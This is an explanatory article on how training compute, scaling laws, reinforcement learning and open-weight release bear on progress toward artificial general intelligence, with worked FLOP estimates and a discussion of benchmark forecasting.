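# Compute and open model release in the debate about progress toward artificial general intelligence

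## What compute and model weights are, and why people argue about them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. People who argue about how soon it might arrive, and who would have it, often focus on compute and model weights. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train and run AI models, and the chips that supply it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Researchers disagree about whether progress comes mainly from more compute or from better methods. Developers and governments disagree about whether companies should publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download.

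### Training and running a small model

In 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, built a family of language models called GPT-2. The smallest has 124 million weights, which is tiny by present standards and keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The calculation runs through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. GPT-2's layers are arranged as a transformer, a design from 2017 that nearly all leading models share. The weights start out random, and so do the predictions. Training software takes a batch of real text, compares the predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed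 to the error. It adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, then takes the next batch.

The usual measure of error for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gives each one the same probability scores about 10.8. A model that gives the right token a 5% chance scores 3.0.

Developers call this stage pre-training, and it was the only training GPT-2 received. Commercial models now also go through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets a reward for success.

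GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (Thomas, 2025), an account of training a base model on a single graphics card, estimates that this is about 10 billion tokens. Training produced a file of 124 million numbers, which takes up about half a gigabyte if each number takes four bytes. Anyone who has that file can run the model with a short program that carries out the multiplications.

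The unit for counting compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. A rule for estimating the total comes from the appendix to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the analysis better known as *AI and compute* (2018). For each token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, so training triples the figure. For the small GPT-2 and 10 billion tokens:

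2 × 3 × (1.24 × 10⁸ weights) × (10¹⁰ tokens) ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, and the result deserves about that much trust.

All this arithmetic costs very little. Willison (2024) reported that in May 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, showed how to train a model of this size on 10 billion tokens in 90 minutes for $20. The training ran on a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips, each of which must have averaged about 170 trillion operations a second.

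Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, needs only the forward calculation. This takes 2 FLOP per weight for each token, or about 250 million FLOP per token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 1.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The training run used as much compute as 60 million such answers. A developer pays for training once, while inference costs grow with use. OpenAI believed in 2018 that most neural-network compute was already used for inference. Somebody who downloads the weights pays only for inference.

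Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, involve the same kind of calculation at a scale few organisations can afford. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

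### Hosted, open-weight and open source

A developer can keep a trained model private, give everything away, or do something in between. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access. In the table, an API is an interface that lets other people's software send requests to a model.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing (Google's Flamingo) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or website (Midjourney v7) |
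| API access | Send requests from their own software (Claude 4) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms (GPT-5) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model on their own computers (Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study and rerun the training, within the limits of a licence (BLOOM) |
| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use |

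People usually call models in the top four rows "closed".

Journalists and companies often describe any downloadable model as open source. In software, the phrase means that anyone can read the source code, change it and pass it on. Weights are more like a compiled program, which people can run and even modify without learning how its makers produced it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that "open source" overstates the transparency of most releases, because nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training data and code. According to Bengio and colleagues, Meta's Llama models fall short of open source because their licence restricts use and Meta does not supply the training code.

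submarat's *GPT-2 Small (124M)* provides a retrained version of the small GPT-2 with its weights, code and the name of the public data set. This fuller release lets anyone with one H100, a newer Nvidia chip, repeat the whole training run in about 13 hours.

People do not yet agree on how to use these terms, however. *Open and Closed* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, classifies models only by licence. It calls a model "fully open" if it has a recognised open source licence, whether or not its training data is public, and "open weight" if it comes with restrictions, as Llama does. A model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024 is "fully open" by this definition, while Bengio and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, as weights only.

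In the debate about release, the most important distinction is whether outsiders can download the weights. Once they can, licences are a weak barrier to prohibited uses. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it, and developers cannot recall weights that others have copied.

### What would count as AGI

OpenAI alone has described AGI in several ways. Its founding statement (OpenAI, 2015) referred to AI that might reach "human performance on virtually every intellectual task". The OpenAI Charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

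The Charter's wording suggests a test for AGI. One could list the work that people are paid to do and check whether AI does most of it better, without close supervision. The list would presumably include physical work, and a system that outthinks every scientist but needs a person to direct it would not qualify. That system could well count as "generally smarter", a definition that comes with no test. A prediction that more compute will produce AGI may therefore be right under one definition and wrong under the other. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes new OpenAI principles that focus less on AGI and more on present concerns.

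### The positions in each dispute

On compute, one camp holds that progress comes mainly from scale, and that the methods worth having are those that keep improving as compute grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research group updated in November 2026, states, "The story is dominated by scale." The other camp holds that the decisive steps are new ideas, such as network designs or training methods, and that compute without them runs into limits. Many researchers accept that both matter but disagree about how much each contributes.

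The proportions are hard to measure. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the largest GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026 he beat that model's score on a set of 22 evaluations with a training run that took three hours and cost about $73. Chips and methods both improved in those seven years, and the 600-fold fall in cost doesn't show how much each contributed.

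Supporters of open weights argue that most of the world cannot afford to train a leading model, and that publishing the weights lets those people study one, adapt it to their own language or trade, and run it without sending private data to a company. Opponents reply that malicious users can also download the weights and remove the safeguards, and that no one can then monitor or correct their copies. Others, such as Özcan and colleagues, would decide how open to make each model based on tests of its safety. The debate continues, and in July 2026 it centered on Chinese models.

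### How compute became the measure of progress

OpenAI's founders did not at first expect progress to come mainly from scale. In an early email that OpenAI later published, the writer said that "we lack key ideas" and that massive clusters of chips, though well worth having, "play a less important role". By June 2017 the emphasis had moved toward compute. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, began the first of a series of progress updates to Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, with the heading "Compute".

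*AI and compute*, which followed in May 2018, estimated the training compute of well-known results from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. At the Moore's law pace of doubling every two years, it would have grown sevenfold. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a fifteenth of what the small GPT-2 takes.

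OpenAI named algorithms and data as drivers of progress alongside compute, and concentrated on compute partly because it is much easier to count. An appendix lists important results that needed very little compute, among them the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The appendix's figure for that paper converts to about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, almost exactly the compute used in Karpathy's $20 run. Both camps can cite this example, because the design behind every GPT model took very little compute to demonstrate, and later developers got far more out of it by applying far more compute.

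Ten months later, Rich Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He claimed that over 70 years of AI research "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His first example is chess. Researchers had spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Two decades later, search combined with learning by self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if the available compute were fixed, so they build in human knowledge. This helps within a single project, but the gains level off while compute gets cheaper.

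The roboticist Rodney Brooks published an opposing reply, *A Better Lesson*, within about a week. Sutton's own examples give Brooks's side some support. Sutton says modern vision networks keep "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but people devised those notions and built them in. The history supports preferring general methods to detailed human knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that finding those methods is the easy part.

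Sutton relied on the falling price of computation, whereas the growth that OpenAI measured came primarily from researchers paying to use more chips at once. Recent figures from Epoch AI show the same pattern. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has risen by only 49% a year since 2023. Training costs are climbing 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for most of the difference. Budgets cannot grow at that rate indefinitely, so the falling price of computation does not by itself guarantee that training compute will keep growing this fast.

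### From a promise of openness to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its founders qualified this openness from the start. They wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the copy of their statement that Conn (2015) reposted that day in *OpenAI Announced*. The word "safely" is missing from the page now on OpenAI's website.

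Three weeks later, Sutskever was already telling Musk and the other leaders by email that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. OpenAI made the email public in 2024 during its quarrel with Musk. The fuller extract in VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* also includes Sutskever's statement that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was right for the time being because it helped recruitment. Sutskever was responding to an essay about the danger of a very sudden advance. The worry was that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous group with enough hardware. By 2018 OpenAI was stating a milder version publicly, warning in the OpenAI Charter that safety and security concerns will reduce its publishing.

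GPT-2 was the first well-known test. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications" and released a much smaller one, the 124-million-weight model used in the examples above. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, allowing time between them to look for misuse, and released the full model that November.

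Researchers split over the decision. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, urged the company to publish. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, in the same magazine, defended the delay, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make. But the withheld model cost about $43,000 to train, so any well-funded laboratory could afford to build its own. Withholding the weights could delay others by some months, but not much longer.

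OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until August 2025, and in the meantime other companies released theirs. Meta gave the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week copies were circulating on the open internet. From that July, Meta offered new versions for download under its own licence. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Bengio and colleagues judge its performance comparable, on a number of benchmarks, to that of o1, a closed model that OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier.

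R1 made it hard to discuss compute and release separately. A frontier training run concentrates compute in one company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's supply of chips at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. Publishing the weights gives the result of such a run to people who own none of those chips. They still need compute to use it. The small GPT-2 runs on any laptop, while the largest open-weight models need a server full of data-centre chips. Whoever controls the supply of chips can still limit who trains a frontier model from scratch and how many copies run at once, but not who has a model that is already public.

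## How more compute makes models more capable

The calculation used for the small GPT-2's training compute also works for much larger transformers. Researchers write it as C = 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (which they usually call parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. In pre-training, a developer with more compute can build a bigger model, train it on more text, or do some of each. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or compute, help developers choose among these options.

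### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that error falls along a power law, in which multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. They fitted one formula for each input, assuming the others were plentiful:

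L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, the average of −ln *p* over many tokens. In the last formula, the unit of compute is one day of calculation at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Loss falls slowly as models and compute grow, because the exponents in the scaling laws are small. Doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by about 5%. Ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. The network's shape mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

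Kaplan and colleagues advised using extra compute mainly to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely took this approach. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion and MT-NLG has 530 billion, but their developers trained each on only about 300 billion tokens.

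In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind concluded that these models were too large for their compute budgets. They trained over 400 models and used three methods to estimate the best balance between model size and amount of training text. In one method, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes at each. A model that is too small cannot represent everything in the text, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has processed enough text, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. The best model size and the best amount of text both grew roughly with the square root of compute. Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 3.2 times as many weights and tokens.

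To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The largest of the nine earlier budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the advice still worked at about 200 times that scale.

Their third method fitted a single formula to all the runs:

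L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the OpenAI team's different advice to its training schedule. Training software makes smaller adjustments to the weights as a run goes on, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Later work found other causes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews two re-analyses, one of which traces much of the gap to how the OpenAI team counted model size. The team left out the weights that represent the vocabulary, which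 make up nearly a third of the small GPT-2 but a tiny share of a large model. The paper also re-tests the DeepMind advice and finds it robust.

The constants in the formula held up less well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

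The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per weight, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The new fit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods. Error bars as narrow as the original ones would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the DeepMind team's lead authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. Rounding in the published constants made the fit even worse.

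### What ten times the compute buys

For Chinchilla, 6ND gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The table starts at this value, and compute increases tenfold at each step, with the number of weights and the number of tokens each growing by a factor of √10 (about 3.2).

| Compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Predicted loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
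|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

With the original constants, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.07 and the next by 0.05. A second drop as large as the first would take a further 35-fold increase. These diminishing returns follow from the exponents. Halving the penalty for a finite model takes about 8 times the weights, and halving the penalty for finite text takes about 12 times the tokens. Halving both therefore takes about 90 times the compute, or about 50 times with the corrected constants. Halving both again takes the same multiple of a much larger amount of compute and removes only half as much loss.

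Small differences in loss like these can accompany large differences in performance. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14.4% (as a geometric mean), and ten times the compute raises that to only 15.5%. But the original formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, only about 0.06 above Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Whether lower loss amounts to more general ability is a separate question.

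The lower rows of the table are less reliable than the upper ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of data, because different training conditions give different slopes. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best model size began to grow more slowly at high compute.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the balanced split minimises loss only for a given training budget. Developers also pay for inference. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Meta trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the balanced amount. That takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the corrected constants, a balanced split of the same compute would produce a model of 229 billion weights with a predicted loss of 1.92, against 1.93 for Llama 3.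 These losses are only a guide because Meta's text differs from DeepMind's, but they suggest that Meta accepted a slightly higher loss for a model that costs less than a third as much to run. People who download the weights benefit most, since they pay only for inference. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the reasoning to models that make many attempts at each question, where the saving applies to every attempt.

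### Growth in training compute and the supply of text

Each tenfold step in the table takes about 17 months at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measures. The compute trend among the top five models has risen roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100 chips.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by lasting longer or using a larger share of all chips. Epoch AI says its trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

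A shortage of training text is harder to solve by spending money. If model size and training text grow at the same rate, a fivefold increase in compute each year requires 2.2 times as much text each year. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion weights needs about 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one with 10 trillion weights needs 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the present pace, compute would grow a hundredfold in less than three years. The larger model would need 14 times as much text as Meta reportedly used for Llama 3.

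If a developer cannot find more text, the formula's penalty for finite text stays the same however large the model gets. For 15 trillion tokens, the corrected constants put that penalty at about 0.03, so no model trained on that much text could get below a loss of about 1.85. That limit is still well below the 1.93 predicted for Llama 3. A shortage of text would therefore reduce the return on compute gradually, and developers would first notice it when bigger models improved less than expected.

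This calculation assumes fresh text of constant quality. Developers can also reuse text, as DeepMind did when it trained Chinchilla on Wikipedia 3.4 times over, or select better text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite DeepSeek's finding that higher-quality data favours larger models with fewer tokens per weight. Several recent studies start from a shortage of text rather than of compute, including *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026).

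### Spending compute on reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets developers use more compute without much new text, because the model generates its own training material. It does require tasks whose results can be scored, such as mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used about 53,000 such problems and went through them repeatedly. At each step the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 48 problems. The software scored every solution against the average for the same problem, then adjusted the weights to make the better solutions more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are right. Each right solution then counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero, so the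 model learns only from problems it solves some of the time.

It is unclear whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, down from 3.24. On many benchmarks, especially in mathematics, it did better than the original when each had one attempt but worse when each had 1,024. This suggests that training had concentrated the model on approaches it already favoured and made some rarer but valid ones harder to reach.

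By contrast, on BoxNet, a puzzle the original model seldom solved, success with one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9% after training, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Across the questions that Cheng and colleagues examined, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But 16 answers is a small sample, and the original model might have produced those approaches with more attempts.

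Pre-training loss falls along a power law, but the share of problems a model solves cannot exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems solved after spending compute C on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a tenth of C_mid gives 9% of the gain and ten times C_mid gives 91%. Most of the gain therefore comes during the hundredfold increase in compute between those two points, and the next hundredfold increase adds very little.

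Researchers tested the curve on a model with 8 billion weights. They used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) to predict the result at 100,000, and the prediction was close. The ceiling depended on the training method. Doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger model also raised the ceiling, and matched the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A flattening curve is therefore evidence about one method, model and set of problems, and the next change of method may raise the ceiling.

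Later studies found that such forecasts are more reliable in some settings than in others. Cheng and colleagues tried both S-shaped curves and straight lines against the logarithm of compute, and found that reliability varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied agents that play two video games, with no language model involved. The average game score was too uneven to extrapolate. Extrapolation worked better when they compared agents' scores on the same game levels and converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 Elo points in one game and 241 in the other, and this held up to 100 times the compute used for the fit. On the usual Elo scale, a 224-point lead means winning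 about 78% of the time. Zheng and colleagues still doubt that every task has a scaling law, because in one game the best model size at first shrank as compute grew.

### Longer reasoning, and whether the gains cost too much

Reinforcement learning also teaches language models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each extra token requires another 2N FLOP, and in very long texts the compute per token rises because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. Longer reasoning therefore uses more inference compute to produce better answers, and the operator must supply that compute again for every question.

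Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that these gains take a lot of compute. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. In the first, 100 times the inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while in the second, 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times the compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar pattern, with 10,000 times the training compute raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

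Ord then compares this with pre-training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Estimates by Epoch AI and another researcher suggest that a comparable gain takes 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so a gain of that size would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

Part of Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning gives a model little to learn from. According to a companion essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, each token of pre-training text can carry up to 16 bits of information, though only a few once the model predicts well. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, and the model may have to write more than 10,000 tokens to get it. This helps explain why reinforcement learning needs so much compute, but a constant inefficiency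 would only shift the curve towards higher compute. The curve would become flatter if the inefficiency grew during training, which could happen if the model's solutions keep getting longer.

Ord argues that reasoning models improved quickly despite these poor returns because developers had started with very little reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once the two use equal amounts, as a chart from xAI suggested for its Grok 4 model in July 2025, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times. Ord expected at most one more jump that added little to total compute, after which developers would have to rely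 on longer reasoning, which requires extra compute each time the model is used.

In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, but adds that the training also lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. It also questions the evidence, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Training methods have also improved. With the method that Khatri and colleagues recommend, performance rises more than twice as steeply as with an older standard method, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3.

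Ord's largest figure is very sensitive to that slope. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases in compute as inference, instead of twice as many, a GPT-sized step would take about 30,000 times the compute. If it needed the same number, the step would take 1,000 times the compute. The charts support the claim that reinforcement learning raised AIME scores less efficiently than inference in 2024 and 2025, but they cannot support a precise estimate for a millionfold increase in compute.

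The reply is stronger on recurring costs. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on them. Falling prices help people who want last year's capability more than those who want the newest, because the latter still pay the full price of long reasoning.

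### Faster progress since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

The two rates, 14 and 6, cover different periods. The slower series runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was nearly flat for the first year, which explains much of the gap between the rates, but rose by 11 points in the last year, from 126.5 to 137.6. Progress had therefore sped up among models that did not reason at length. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which did not separate the two kinds of model, dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released.

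The index does not show the slowdown one might expect from Ord's argument. The best score rose from 150.3 in October 2025, the month of his essay, to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 18 points a year. But Ord's claim was about the contribution of compute, and better methods could have made up for weaker returns from it.

Epoch AI has also tested whether progress has accelerated on four measures of capability. On three, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, built from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Developers increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and the use of written reasoning over the same few months, so the timing cannot show how much each contributed.

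## What scaling evidence shows about general intelligence

The scaling hypothesis holds that larger models, trained with more compute and data but roughly the present methods, will eventually reach general intelligence. Its main evidence is the steady fall in loss, which measures only how well a model predicts text. Inferring future AGI from this trend requires assuming that lower loss brings higher test scores, that the scores reflect broad ability, and that the trend will last long enough.

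In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that most other methods only make use of it. This is plausible, because a model that predicts the next line of a proof well has probably learned something about proofs. But a model can also lower its loss by learning stock phrases and house styles, and the average loss doesn't show which kind of learning produced the improvement.

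### From lower loss to higher scores

Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling. MMLU, the exam set on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, offers four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the ceiling near 93%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%.

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. When nearly all the questions are too hard, a better model scores only slightly higher. Once many questions are close to what the model can answer, a small improvement turns many wrong answers into right ones. Scores then level off because only the hardest and the faulty questions remain. The 3.8-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 therefore doesn't mean that progress had almost stopped. Forecasting is hardest at the bottom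 of the curve, because scores near the guessing rate could be followed by a steep rise soon, a gentle rise later or no rise at all.

Scores on some tasks seem to jump abruptly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which smaller models scored about as well as chance and larger ones did far better. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. For example, suppose a ten-token answer earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its expected score is *p*¹⁰, so steady gains in *p* can produce an abrupt rise in the score.

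| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, the jump in its scores became a gradual climb. This explains the jumps, but a total with most of the digits right is still of little use to people who need the correct one. Smoother scoring rules also don't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models still stay at chance until their loss falls below a threshold.

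Average scores across many tasks are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), Owen extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in compute. The forecasts missed by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. OpenAI did better in one case, when it used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to closely predict GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems. But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results and found smooth, predictable scaling in only 39% of cases.

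After OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The lack of such predictions is a serious gap in the argument for AGI, because an AI that can do most intellectual work needs many particular abilities, and a good forecast of average loss doesn't show which of them will be missing.

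### How the ECI puts models on one scale

Any one benchmark is informative only while models are on the steep part of its curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which assumes an S-shaped curve for every benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2.09 and α = 4, the three models would score 12%, 50% and 90% respectively.

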